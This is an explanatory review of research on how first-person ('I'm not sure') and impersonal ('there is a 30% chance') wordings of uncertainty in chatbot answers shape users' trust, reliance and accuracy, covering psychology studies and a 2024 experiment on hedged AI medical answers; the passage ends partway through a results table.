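# First-person and impersonal phrasing of uncertainty in AI outputs

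## How "I'm not sure" differs from "there is a 30% chance"

Chatbots and AI search engines run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever a user types, so their wrong answers often read as fluently as their right ones. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots snippets of news articles and asked them to identify details such as the headline, date and publisher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 67% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, that it never declined to answer, and that only 7.5% of its responses contained a hedge, which is a word or phrase, such as "it's possible", that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim.

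Developers can use several formats to warn users that an answer is uncertain. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on helping users handle uncertainty in long AI answers, lists numbers (probabilities, confidence scores), graphics and plain language. Within plain language, developers can choose between first-person and impersonal phrasing. First-person phrasing, such as "I'm not sure", describes the system as uncertain. Impersonal phrasing, such as "there is a 30% chance", states the uncertainty without mentioning who is uncertain.

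### One answer in five wordings

Suppose a user asks an AI system in what year builders finished a certain bridge. The system's best answer is 1874, and its estimated probability of being right is 30%. (The bridge is invented, and so is the number.) The same answer could appear on the screen in any of these forms:

- "I'm not sure, but 1874."
- "It's unclear, but 1874."
- "I'm 30% sure it was 1874."
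- "There is a 30% chance it was 1874."
- "1874. This system's answers to questions like this one have been right 30% of the time."

The sentence about past answers is a track-record statement, which describes how often a system's answers of a given kind have been right. It is about the system even though it doesn't contain the word "I".

None of these wordings can correct a bad estimate. The 30% is useful to the reader only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often the answers given with it are right. Of 100 answers marked "30%", about 30 should be right. If only 20 are, the gap is 10 points. Researchers often average such gaps into one figure, the expected calibration error, weighting each confidence level by how often the system uses it. If the same system also marked 300 answers "90%" and got 210 of them right, a gap of 20 points, its overall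 error would be a quarter of 10 plus three quarters of 20, or 17.5 points. Ulmer and colleagues tested several commercial models available at the time and found errors of up to 44%. The errors changed with the social setting in the prompt, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, even when the trivia questions stayed the same.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A historian who half-remembers the bridge might have a credence of 0.3 that its date is 1874. Whether the AI system's 0.3 is a credence depends on whether the system has beliefs at all, so "estimated probability" is the safer name.

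### Four differences

People usually contrast first-person and impersonal phrasing by comparing "I'm not sure" with "there is a 30% chance". These differ in four ways at once: who is uncertain, the key word, whether the uncertainty is expressed in words or as a number, and what the uncertainty is about. The table lists all five wordings. Its last column gives the most likely reading, since short hedges can be read in more than one way.

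| Wording | Who is uncertain | Key word | Words or number | What the uncertainty is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but 1874" | the system | "sure" | words | the answer |
| "It's unclear, but 1874" | nobody in particular | "unclear" | words | the event |
| "I'm 30% sure it was 1874" | the system | "sure" | number | the answer |
| "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" | nobody in particular | "chance" | number | the event |
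| Track-record statement | nobody in particular | "right" | number | the system |

The most obvious difference is the pronoun. Psychologists have linked "I am" to internal uncertainty, which is seen as coming from someone's lack of knowledge, and "it is" to external uncertainty, which is seen as coming from the world itself. But the pronoun can change without changing the strength of the hedge. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) collected fifty expressions of certainty and uncertainty to insert into prompts for language models. They coded each one for several features, including personal pronouns, to see how these affected the models' answers. Their numerical phrases included both first-person ones ("I'm 90% certain") and impersonal ones ("70% chance it's").

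"Sure" and "chance" also suit different kinds of uncertainty. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, point out that "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer than the Nile" sounds more natural than "I think there is a 75% chance" that it is. Both sentences contain "I", so the pronoun can't explain the difference. For coin flips, the "chance" phrasing sounds more natural. Uncertainty about a river's length is epistemic, meaning it concerns a fact that someone could know, while uncertainty about a coin flip is aleatory, meaning the outcome is a matter of chance. "Sure" therefore suits the bridge example, because the bridge's date is as fixed as a river's length.

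"Not sure" gives the reader almost nothing to calculate with, and even milder words cover a wide range of probabilities. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A figure like 30% is more specific, though listeners tend to take round numbers as approximate, and it can suggest unjustified precision. Adding a number also changes what the speaker expresses. As Ülkümen and colleagues note, negative expressions such as "uncertain" and "doubtful" don't combine naturally with numbers. Hardly anyone would say "I'm 70% unsure", so the numerical version of "I'm not sure" is "I'm 30% sure", which expresses some confidence instead of a lack of it.

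The least visible of the four is what the uncertainty is about. It can be about the event (the bridge being finished), the answer ("1874"), or the system that produced the answer. Ülkümen and colleagues use a quiz question to separate the event from the answer. Someone who says "I am 90% sure that the capital of Turkey is Ankara" is expressing confidence in a piece of knowledge. The same person can put a 90% chance on having answered the question correctly, which may reflect how often they tend to be right when they feel this confident. In the table, the last column changes with the pronoun, but it doesn't have to. For example, "There is a 30% chance that 1874 is the right answer" is about the answer but has no "I".

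Readers of a short hedge have to infer why the system is uncertain, and they reach different conclusions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 186 people who had used an AI search engine with hedged answers why they thought it expressed uncertainty. A majority (102) attributed it to the system's inability to answer the particular question, while ten attributed it to the difficulty of the question itself.

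The target of the doubt can also affect what people do next. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty marks on single tokens (words or pieces of words), on relations within the answer, and on the whole output. Token-level marks raised agreement with the AI. Marks on relations or on the whole output made users less confident in their own final answers, and marks on relations also led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. The experiment varied how finely the display divided an answer, which is slightly different from whether the doubt is about an event, an answer or the system. The results are still a reason to list the target separately from the pronoun in the table.

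### Why the pronoun can't take the credit

Suppose a researcher asks when an old bridge was built and shows half of a group of users the answer "I'm not sure, but 1874" and the other half "There is a 30% chance it was 1874." The users who saw "I'm not sure" reject the answer more often. This could be because "I" makes people cautious, but it could also be because "not sure" sounds worse than 30%, because people skim past numbers, or because doubt about an answer worries them more than doubt about a bridge. The comparison can show that the two phrases have different effects, but not which part of the wording is responsible.

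To isolate the effect of the pronoun, a researcher has to keep the rest of the wording the same. Comparing "I'd say there is a 30% chance it was 1874" with "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" comes close.

Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, studied how wording changes people's view of a statement and its speaker. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, replied that two of the five studies compared "I am X% certain" with "There is an X% probability", which differ in both subject and key word. Two others kept "certain" constant, but none of the five measured the effect of the key word separately from that of the subject.

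Fox and Ülkümen varied the subject and the uncertainty word separately. They had 192 people rate eight sentences, all giving rain tomorrow an 80% likelihood, on a scale from 1 (the speaker's own subjective opinion) to 4 (objective facts, computation or consensus). "I am 80% sure" scored 2.08 and "There is an 80% chance" scored 3.01. These two sentences differ in both subject and uncertainty word, so they can't show which caused the gap. The mixed versions showed that nearly all of it came from the subject. "It is 80% sure", which changes only the subject, scored 2.89. "I'd say there is an 80% chance", which keeps the first-person speaker but uses "chance", scored 1.81, slightly lower than "I am 80% sure".

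A second rating, of whether the speaker seemed to reason from the current signs of rain or from how often it rains after such signs, showed the opposite pattern. The key word had a small effect (0.13 points on a four-point scale), and the grammatical subject had no significant effect. Which feature matters more therefore depends on what is measured. All eight sentences contained a number and were about the weather, so the study doesn't show how the pronoun works in a hedge without a number, or in a chatbot's answer about something else, such as a bridge.

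The AI experiment closest to the bridge example, by Kim and colleagues, has a milder version of the same problem. Its first-person hedges began with "I'm not certain" or "I'm not sure" and continued with phrases like "but I would guess" or "but it seems to me". Its impersonal hedges began with "It's unclear", "It's not clear" or "There is uncertainty" and continued with "but it seems like". Neither set has numbers, which removes one of the four differences but also means the study provides no evidence about "30%". The pronoun still changes along with the words around it ("sure" becomes "clear", and "guess" is dropped), so any effect can be attributed only to the hedge as a whole.

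Those surrounding words can matter a great deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the openings of AI answers to hard questions about capital cities, without the city itself, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The first-person openings included both "I'm certain it's" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Nearly 90% chose to rely on the system when the opening expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look the answer up when it expressed uncertainty.

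A study that crossed all four differences would need 24 wordings (two options for each of the first three, three for what the uncertainty is about), and some of them would be very unnatural English. In "It is 30% sure it was 1874", for example, it is unclear what the first "it" refers to.

### Two questions about the choice

Each phrasing can be judged by its effect on overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance, which means rejecting one that is right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers, each with a 30% chance of being right. A user who accepts them all overrelies 70 times, and one who rejects them all underrelies 30 times. A phrase that only makes users warier reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, and whether that is an improvement depends on how often the system is right and how harmful each mistake is. *Referential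 Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that hedging lowered users' confidence and their acceptance of answers without making the users more accurate. To evaluate "I'm not sure", one therefore has to ask whether people reject more of the wrong answers while still accepting the right ones, not only whether they trust the system less.

The two phrasings may also differ in what they imply about the system. "I'm 30% sure it was 1874" is a self-ascription, a statement in which a speaker attributes a state or property to itself, here a degree of sureness. A self-representation is an internal state of a system that stands for the system itself or for one of its own states. Either can exist without the other. A crate with a sticker that reads "I am fragile" has the words of a self-ascription on it but no internal state to match. A laptop keeps a reading of its own battery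 charge and can use it to decide when to shut down, without displaying a word about it. An AI system that outputs "I'm not sure" might resemble the crate, the laptop with a message added, or neither. "There is a 30% chance" contains no self-ascription, so it can seem the cautious option for a developer who doesn't want to imply that the system represents itself or has inner states. But it may still imply this, and it may also misdescribe the bridge's date, which was never a matter of chance.

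## What people infer from "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

Much of the psychological research on how people word their doubts goes back to *Variants of Uncertainty*, a 1982 essay by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It distinguishes internal uncertainty, such as wondering whether you got a trivia question right, from external uncertainty, such as wondering whether the home team will win a football match.

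People can reason about external uncertainty by looking only at the case at hand (singular reasoning) or by treating it as one of many similar cases (distributional reasoning). A bettor uses the first when judging a racehorse by its current health and the second when counting how often it has won before. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that most real doubts mix internal and external uncertainty.

They also proposed a quick language test, checking whether "the probability is" or "my probability is" sounds more natural. Fox and Ülkümen note in their 2017 comment that the essay relied on readers' intuitions for this test and offered no data. Later researchers collected data but disagree about what it means.

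### "Sure" for facts, "chance" for dice

In April 2011 Barack Obama had to decide whether to order a raid on a compound in Pakistan without being certain that Osama bin Laden was living there. He later called it "a 55/45 situation". *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) opens with this case. Bin Laden either was or wasn't in the compound, so this part of Obama's uncertainty was epistemic, even though "55/45" sounds like the odds in a game of chance.

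Epistemic uncertainty is often internal, and many researchers use "epistemic" and "internal" interchangeably, but Ülkümen and colleagues distinguish them. Suppose two people estimate whether a man called Aaron will finish a project on time. One says "I am 80% sure", perhaps after imagining him work through the remaining steps. The other says "I'd say there is an 80% chance", perhaps after remembering how often he meets his deadlines. The uncertainty is external in both cases because it is about Aaron. But the first person treats his success as something one could know, while the second treats it as partly random.

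To see whether writers and speakers follow this pattern, Ülkümen and colleagues searched two years of New York Times articles for confidence words ("sure", "confident", "certain") and likelihood words ("chance", "likely", "likelihood", "probability"). They found 965 usable statements, 604 of them with likelihood words. Speakers used likelihood words 94% of the time when a prediction rested on calculation or logic, and 51% of the time when it rested on intuition or had no stated basis. They used likelihood words in 69% of cases when they had no control over the event, but in only 21% when they had some influence over it. They also used likelihood words more often for future events (71%) than for past ones (45%).

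The same researchers then asked 154 students to pick the more natural of two templates, "I am __% sure" and "I think there is an __% chance", for events such as their own grades or intelligent life on other planets, and to fill in a number. The more knowable an event seemed to the students, the more often they picked "sure". They also picked "chance" 68% of the time for events they put at 50% or below, and "sure" 62% of the time for events they put above 50%. These two patterns favour different phrasings for the bridge answer from the previous section, because the bridge's date is a knowable fact, which favours "sure", but 30% is a low number, which favours "chance".

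Listeners make similar connections. In another experiment, students read about Colin, who was "70% sure" he would win a poker tournament, and Shane, who thought there was "a 70% chance" that he would. They decided which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. The 105 students who always matched paired thoughts to different speakers made an average of 7.8 predicted matches out of ten, compared with the five expected from guessing.

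The key word can also change how people weigh evidence. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students how likely it was that a friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. The students had a vague or a clearer impression of having seen the cap, and they knew how often Tom wore one. Those who completed "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, and those who completed "I'd say there is a __% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habits. The two groups' estimates did not differ significantly overall.

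In all three experiments, both wordings had a first-person speaker, so the results are good evidence about "sure" and "chance" but no evidence about "I" and "it".

### What the grammatical subject marks

Researchers agree that "I am 70% certain" and "It is 70% certain" make different impressions, but disagree about why. Løhre and Teigen, in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, treat the grammatical subject as a marker of the uncertainty's source, which is the speaker for "I am" and the world for "it is". Fox and Ülkümen treat the subject as a marker of subjectivity, meaning whether a statement sounds like the speaker's opinion or objective fact. In their view, listeners infer from the key word, rather than the subject, whether the matter is knowable or random.

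The two views are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same answer. "I'm not sure when the bridge opened" expresses the speaker's own doubt and also sounds like an opinion. "I'd say there is an 80% chance of rain" is more useful for distinguishing them because the uncertainty is in the weather but the speaker is giving an opinion.

Løhre and Teigen objected to sentences of this kind in the earlier work of Fox, Ülkümen and Malle. They read the sentences as expressing "internal uncertainty about an external uncertainty" and doubted that people always talk this way. Fox and Ülkümen replied that they had added "I'd say" deliberately, so that every sentence would have a first-person speaker and only the key word would vary. They also objected that Løhre and Teigen had never isolated the key word, which led them to run the study with eight sentences about rain.

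That study also has a flaw. Teigen and Løhre (2017) pointed out in *Expressing (un)certainty in no uncertain terms* that "I think there is an 80% probability" has two subjects and two expressions of uncertainty ("think" and "80% probability"), while "There is an 80% probability" has one of each. The extra "I think" could make the sentence seem to convey less than 80%.

The main result holds even when the two phrasings have the same structure. Participants rated "I am 80% certain" 2.22 and "It is 80% certain" 3.04 on the four-point scale from opinion to fact. Changing the subject moved the rating by about 0.8 points across the "certain" and "sure" sentences, and by almost 1.2 across the "probability" and "chance" sentences, where the first-person versions added "I think" or "I'd say". Those extra words may explain the difference of about a third of a point between the two groups, but not the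 0.8.

Løhre and Teigen had also suggested that the grammatical subject was "perhaps more important" than the key word. Fox and Ülkümen declined to rank the two features. The subject had by far the larger effect in their data, but the two effects were measured on different rating scales, one of which they had devised for that study. They suggested comparing how both features affect a single behaviour, such as whether patients follow a doctor's advice.

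Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, found another problem in Løhre and Teigen's materials. In one experiment, participants filled in the percentage in a football prediction and then judged the speaker. They chose 57% on average for "I am __% certain" and 45% for "It is __% certain". They also judged the "I am" speaker to be more of a fan of the team, but that speaker had given the team better odds, which could have the same effect whatever the phrasing.

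### When speakers choose "I" and when they choose "it"

To vary only the grammatical subject, Juanchich and colleagues left out numbers and used only phrases built on "certain", which works with both "I am" and "it is" and can express anything from a fairly low probability to full certainty. Two of their four experiments were about speakers and two were about listeners.

In Experiment 1, 212 online participants chose the most suitable sentence in several short scenarios. One concerned the roll of a die. For an outcome with an 83% probability, 60.6% of participants chose a sentence with "I am", and for an outcome with a 50% probability 39.8% did. The source of uncertainty can't explain this, because a die is equally random whichever outcome one asks about. People seem to prefer putting their own name to a prediction when it is a confident one. (The less confident phrase was also a negative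 one, "not certain", so people may simply have been avoiding "I am not".)

Participants also tended to use the same phrasing as the person they were talking to, whether they agreed or disagreed. Among those who had to disagree, 64.2% used "I" when the other speaker had said "I am certain that Laura will pass her exam", and 70.1% used "it" when the speaker had said "It is certain". In the last scenario, two weather forecasters contradicted each other about rain. Participants thought the forecasters disagreed equally strongly whether both said "I am" or both said "It is".

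In Experiment 2, 131 students at a Norwegian university read ten statements, each in an "I am" and an "It is" version, and marked which version was more natural. The statements covered known facts, partly predictable future events, and matters that nobody can know for certain.

| Kind | Statement | Wording | Chose "I am" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | The UN was founded after the war | almost certain | 92.4% |
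| Known | Sweden won its last match against Denmark | uncertain | 96.2% |
| Known | Lithuania is south of Latvia | uncertain | 95.4% |
| Known | Toulouse is in France | certain | 68.7% |
| Predictable | Spain will reach the 2012 European Championship | quite certain | 57.3% |
| Predictable | Sweden will win its next match against Denmark | uncertain | 37.7% |
| Predictable | What I will do tomorrow | not certain | 95.4% |
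| Predictable | Hans will accept the offer | not certain | 65.6% |
| Unknowable | There is life on other planets | quite certain | 48.9% |
| Unknowable | Robin Hood actually lived | not certain | 26.0% |

On average, the students chose "I am" in 88.2% of cases for known facts, 64.0% for predictable events and 37.4% for unknowable matters. Their choice depended on whether anyone could know the answer, not on whether the event was in the past. For example, three quarters of the students preferred "It is not certain" when the question was whether Robin Hood had existed.

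The averages for the two less knowable groups are less reliable than the one for known facts. Only two statements were unknowable, and the students split almost evenly on the one about life on other planets. The predictable group includes a statement about the speaker's own plans, where "I" is natural for other reasons, and without it that group's average falls to 53.5%. The statements also came in a fixed order, so the one about Sweden's next match appeared soon after the one about its last match, and the contrast may have pushed some students towards "it".

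Juanchich and colleagues take this experiment as support for the source account. If "it" marked objectivity, they argue, participants should have linked it to settled facts, but they linked it to Robin Hood. The subjectivity account may still be able to explain this result, because the objective end of Fox and Ülkümen's scale included consensus. Most informed people are unsure whether Robin Hood lived, while uncertainty about where Lithuania lies is particular to the person who has it. "It is uncertain" could therefore mark a doubt that everyone shares, even if the topic has no settled answer. The experiment can't rule this out, because unknowable matters are also the ones that everybody is unsure about.

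Both accounts have the same practical implication. Someone who has forgotten when the bridge was finished would normally say "I'm not certain", while "It is uncertain when the bridge was finished" would suit a date that historians can't establish.

### What listeners conclude about the speaker

In Experiment 3, 256 native French speakers read three predictions about German football matches by a man called Leo, supposedly a randomly selected participant in a survey on football knowledge. Leo was "very uncertain" that one team would win, "not certain" about another and "almost certain" about a third. Some participants read all three predictions with "I am" and the others read them with "It is". All participants then rated, on five-point scales, how much Leo knew about the teams, whether he supported the team in question, whether the prediction rested on statistics, how informative it was, and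 whether they would use it if they were betting.

Using "I am" rather than "It is" made no significant difference to how likely people thought the team was to win. On a scale from 0 (certain not to win) to 10 (certain to win), they rated its chances at 3.22 for "very uncertain", 4.34 for "not certain" and 7.67 for "almost certain". Any other effect of using "I am" or "It is" must therefore have come from something besides a different estimate of the team's chances.

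Participants rated the "It is" predictions as more informative and based more on statistics. The wording made no difference to whether Leo seemed to support the team. "It is" made him seem better informed when the prediction was "not certain" or "almost certain", but not when it was "very uncertain". Across all three predictions, the difference in how knowledgeable he seemed wasn't significant.

According to the results section, the ratings for betting followed the same pattern. But in their general discussion, Juanchich and colleagues describe the opposite, with people preferring "I" for high probabilities and "it" for low ones. The finding about informativeness is clearer, but participants were told to pick one of two web links at random, so the experimenters didn't control who read which version.

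Leo was an ordinary member of the public. In Experiment 4, Juanchich and colleagues varied the speaker's expertise. They told 81 psychology students about Miro, who was either a novice who had watched some of the league's matches five years earlier and had never read a football magazine, or an expert who had watched every match for five years and read several magazines. Each student judged two of his predictions, one "very uncertain" and one "almost certain", both phrased with "I am" or both with "It is".

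Averaged over both versions of Miro, the choice between "I am" and "It is" had no significant effect on any of the eight judgments, but its effect on three of them reversed between the expert and the novice. Students thought the expert knew more when he said "I am", and the novice knew more when he said "It is". The same reversal appeared in how far the prediction encouraged them to bet and how strongly Miro seemed to support the team. Their own willingness to bet showed a similar pattern, but it was not significant (p = 0.07). The phrasing had no effect on how wrong or how blameworthy Miro would be if the team lost, or on whether he seemed to rely on intuition. It also had no effect on whether he seemed to rely on earlier results, which fits poorly with Experiment 3, where "It is" had made predictions look more statistical.

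A sensible explanation of the reversal is that "I" directs attention to the speaker's own judgment, which listeners value if the speaker is an expert, while "it" suggests that the prediction rests on something outside the speaker, which reassures them if the speaker is a novice. Juanchich and colleagues point out that their results also fit the subjectivity account. The data don't show whether listeners trust an expert's internal knowledge or subjective opinion.

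The evidence for the reversal is suggestive but thin. The 81 students were split into four groups of about twenty. The three significant reversals had p-values of 0.011, 0.011 and 0.026, and none meets the strictest common correction for testing eight judgments, which requires a value below about 0.006. But all three are in the same direction, and an older study with different materials found a similar pattern. In that unpublished 1997 study by Fox and Malle, which Juanchich and colleagues describe, most people preferred a professor's advice in a first-person confidence phrase and an undergraduate's advice in a likelihood phrase.

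### Effects on advice and persuasion

Løhre and Teigen asked how probable success would have to be before one should advise a patient to take a new treatment. According to Juanchich and colleagues, the average answer was about 60% for an external phrase ("there is a 60% probability") and about 69% for an internal one ("I am 69% certain"). A doctor who thinks "there is a 65% probability" that the treatment will work would therefore be above the average threshold, while a doctor who is "65% certain" would be below it. Løhre and Teigen found the same pattern for advice on exam revision.

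(Juanchich and colleagues later refer to this finding the other way round, as if people needed less internal certainty. The title of the original paper, with its 60% probability and 70% certainty, fits the first version.)

Fox and Malle's 1997 work seems to point in the opposite direction. They asked people to choose between two houses based on earthquake risk. An expert described one with "I believe there is a 95% chance" that it would withstand an earthquake of magnitude 7 or less, and the other with "I am 95% sure" that it would. Between 60% and 70% preferred the second house, and two other stories gave similar results.

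The conflict is smaller than it looks, because both descriptions of the houses begin with "I". They differ in using "sure" or "chance", and the "chance" version also starts with "I believe", which might have sounded like an extra hedge. The speaker was also an expert, and "I am sure" seems to work best for experts. The house study therefore suggests that "95% sure" can be persuasive, but not that "I" is more persuasive than "it".

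*How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, by Oba and Berger, studied hedges without numbers and found that those with a personal perspective, such as "I think", persuaded people more than general ones because the speaker seemed more confident. Kim and colleagues drew on this work for their experiment with AI answers. The finding concerns hedges that come with a recommendation, such as "I think it's good", which commits the speaker to a view. "I'm not sure" mainly reports the lack of a view, so the first person could make it less persuasive.

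Teigen and Juanchich (2024) note that listeners may take a lack of certainty for a lack of competence, and they cite Løhre and Teigen (2023) on leaders' reluctance to admit uncertainty. A leader who says "It is uncertain whether sales will recover" describes a problem that rival leaders also have, while one who says "I am uncertain" leaves open the possibility that someone better informed would know.

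### When the speaker is a machine

Every speaker in these experiments was a person. In the newspaper study, Ülkümen and colleagues excluded statements by machines and prediction algorithms.

The results are hard to apply to a chatbot mainly because the effect of the wording reversed between experts and novices. The students who judged Miro knew how much football he had watched, but someone who asks a chatbot about a bridge has no such description of the chatbot. The system has learned from more text about bridges than any engineer could read, yet it may still get the date of this one wrong. A user who regards it as an expert might find "I'm almost certain" more convincing than "It's almost certain", and a user who regards it as a novice might react the other way. In an experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the wording could appear to have no effect, as it did when Juanchich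 and colleagues averaged over the two versions of Miro.

Listeners may also imagine different reasoning behind a machine's answer than behind a person's. The newspaper nearly always used likelihood words when a prediction was based on calculation. If users assume that computers calculate everything, "there is a 30% chance" may sound ordinary from a chatbot and add little information, while "I'm 30% sure" may stand out. Experiments with human speakers can't show whether users react this way to chatbots.

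Some of these inferences depend on things a chatbot may not have. Listeners wondered whether Leo and Miro supported the team they were talking about. In Fox and Malle's study, people felt that an expert who used the first person was taking responsibility for the prediction. If a chatbot said "I am almost certain", it is much less obvious whether the system, the company that built it, or nobody would be taking responsibility.

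These experiments also do not measure overreliance. Leo's matches were hypothetical, so his predictions were never right or wrong, and participants' willingness to bet on them shows only how persuasive they were. Juanchich and colleagues advise experts to use "I" and novices to use "it" to be more convincing. If a system is often wrong, more convincing wording could lead users to accept more wrong answers.

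## The main experiment on AI answers: Kim and colleagues, 2024

Kim and colleagues tested first-person and impersonal hedges on AI answers, some right and some wrong, so they could measure overreliance. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

### Eight medical questions

In September 2023, 404 US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. They could use any resource they liked, including a web search. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

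- 104 people saw an AI answer to every question, with no hedges.
- 92 people saw the same answers, half of them with a first-person hedge.
- 94 people saw the same answers, half of them with an impersonal hedge.
- 114 people saw no AI answers and heard nothing about an AI system.

The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which the researchers had queried in July 2023. They presented the answers as the work of a prototype called "AI system A" and warned participants that its responses might be inaccurate. They chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were right and four wrong. Four answers, chosen at random, carried a hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

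The table lists every hedge in the experiment, with the number of questions on which it could appear. None of them contains a number.

| AI's answer | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (4 questions) | "I'm not certain, but it seems to me" (2); "I'm not sure, but it seems like" (2) | "There is uncertainty, but it seems like" (3); "It's unclear, but it seems like" (1) |
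| Right (4 questions) | "I'm not certain, but I would guess" (1); "I'm not sure, but I would guess" (1); "I'm not certain, but I'd guess that" (1); "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that" (1) | "There is uncertainty, but it seems like" (2); "It's unclear, but it seems like" (1); "It's not clear, but it seems like" (1) |

The word "guess" appears only with right answers. If people react differently to "I would guess" and "it seems to me", that difference could distort any comparison between right and wrong answers in the first-person group.

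Each hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened the unhedged answer. One question was whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the drug Ocella. The unhedged answer was "Yes", followed by a statement that it is a serious side effect, so without the "Yes", the hedged answer didn't address whether it was common. The rest of each answer was unchanged, even if it was firmly worded. After "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", the answer about shingles stated flatly that people who have never had chickenpox cannot get shingles. These quirks affect the comparison between hedged and unhedged answers, but they are the same for both kinds of hedge.

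### Results for the four groups

The percentages in the next table are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between questions, so they don't exactly match raw counts.

| Measure | No hedge | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
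| Based the answer on their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The people without AI never saw the system's answers, so their 58.4% is how often their answers happened to match the system's.

Compared with the group that saw no hedges, the first-person group agreed with the AI less often, had less confidence in the AI's answers, was less keen to use it and gave more correct answers. All four differences were statistically significant, so differences this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the hedge had no effect. The impersonal group also agreed less and answered more accurately, but none of its differences from the no-hedge group was significant.

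People with no AI did significantly better than those who saw unhedged answers. The AI was right on 50% of the questions, and Kim and colleagues analyzed those separately from the ones it got wrong. When the AI was right, seeing its unhedged answer raised people's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 64.7% to 33.0%. The loss is about three times the gain, so if people treated a better system the same way, it would have to be right more than about 75% of the time for its unhedged answers to help them.

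With a system this inaccurate, anything that makes people ignore it is likely to improve their accuracy. That may be part of why the first-person hedge helped, and the benefit could shrink or disappear with a more accurate system.

### Did the two hedges differ from each other?

In their abstract, Kim and colleagues report significant effects for first-person hedges and describe the effects of impersonal ones as "weaker and not statistically significant". In their discussion they write that "perspective matters" and suggest that first-person messages engage people more. For the same reason, they warn against first-person expressions of confidence. Readers could easily conclude from this that "I'm not sure" works and "It's unclear" doesn't.

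That conclusion doesn't follow from one significant result and one non-significant result. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this inference very common but incorrect. Two groups can show almost the same effect when only one is significant at the 5% level, for instance because the results in the other group vary more.

In the blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman compares two experiments that find effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and an effect usually has to be about twice its standard error to be significant. The first effect is 2.5 times its standard error and clearly significant, while the second is only equal to its standard error and is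 not significant. The difference between the effects is 15, but because both estimates are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The difference is therefore only 1.1 times its standard error, which is far from significant.

Kim and colleagues directly compared the two hedged groups on thirteen measures, including how humanlike the system seemed. The groups differed significantly only in their intention to use the system, which was 2.91 for first-person hedges and 3.36 for impersonal ones. Accuracy was 4.9 points higher and agreement 2.8 points lower in the first-person group, but these differences were not significant.

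The intention score averages participants' ratings of four statements, made after the last question. The first-person group scored lower than the other group, and the gap was widest on whether participants would feel comfortable depending on the system for an important question (2.36 against 3.06). The gaps were between 0.33 and 0.44 on the other three statements, which were about relying on the system, acting on its information and using it without hesitation. The groups' ratings of the system's competence, honesty and good intentions did not differ significantly.

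One significant difference among thirteen is modest evidence. If the two hedges had identical effects and the thirteen tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The actual chance is probably lower, because the measures overlap and the researchers used a stricter procedure for the final questionnaire. Still, the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

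The other twelve results don't show that the hedges are equivalent either. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* examines how often researchers mistake a nonsignificant result for the absence of an effect, and gives an example of a correct reading: the effect may not exist, or the study may have been too small to find it. Kim and colleagues' study may have been too small. They planned for at least 90 people per group, which would give them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. But the difference between two hedges is likely to be smaller than the difference between a hedge and none, and an experiment of this size could easily miss it.

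### Hedged and unhedged answers within each group

Each person in the hedged groups saw four answers with a hedge and four without, so their reactions to the two kinds can also be compared. For agreement, this comparison favours the impersonal hedge.

| Measure | First-person group: no hedge → hedge | Impersonal group: no hedge → hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 79.5% → 73.4% | 84.7% → 70.9%* |
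| Said they had used the AI's answer | 73.2% → 57.4%* | 79.7% → 62.9%* |
| Based the answer on their own web search | 23.0% → 34.1%* | 19.2% → 26.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.88 → 3.44* | 3.95 → 3.65* |
| Minutes per question | 2.00 → 2.19 | 1.84 → 2.23* |
| Gave the correct answer | 73.6% → 75.7% | 69.4% → 70.3% |

(An asterisk marks a significant change.)

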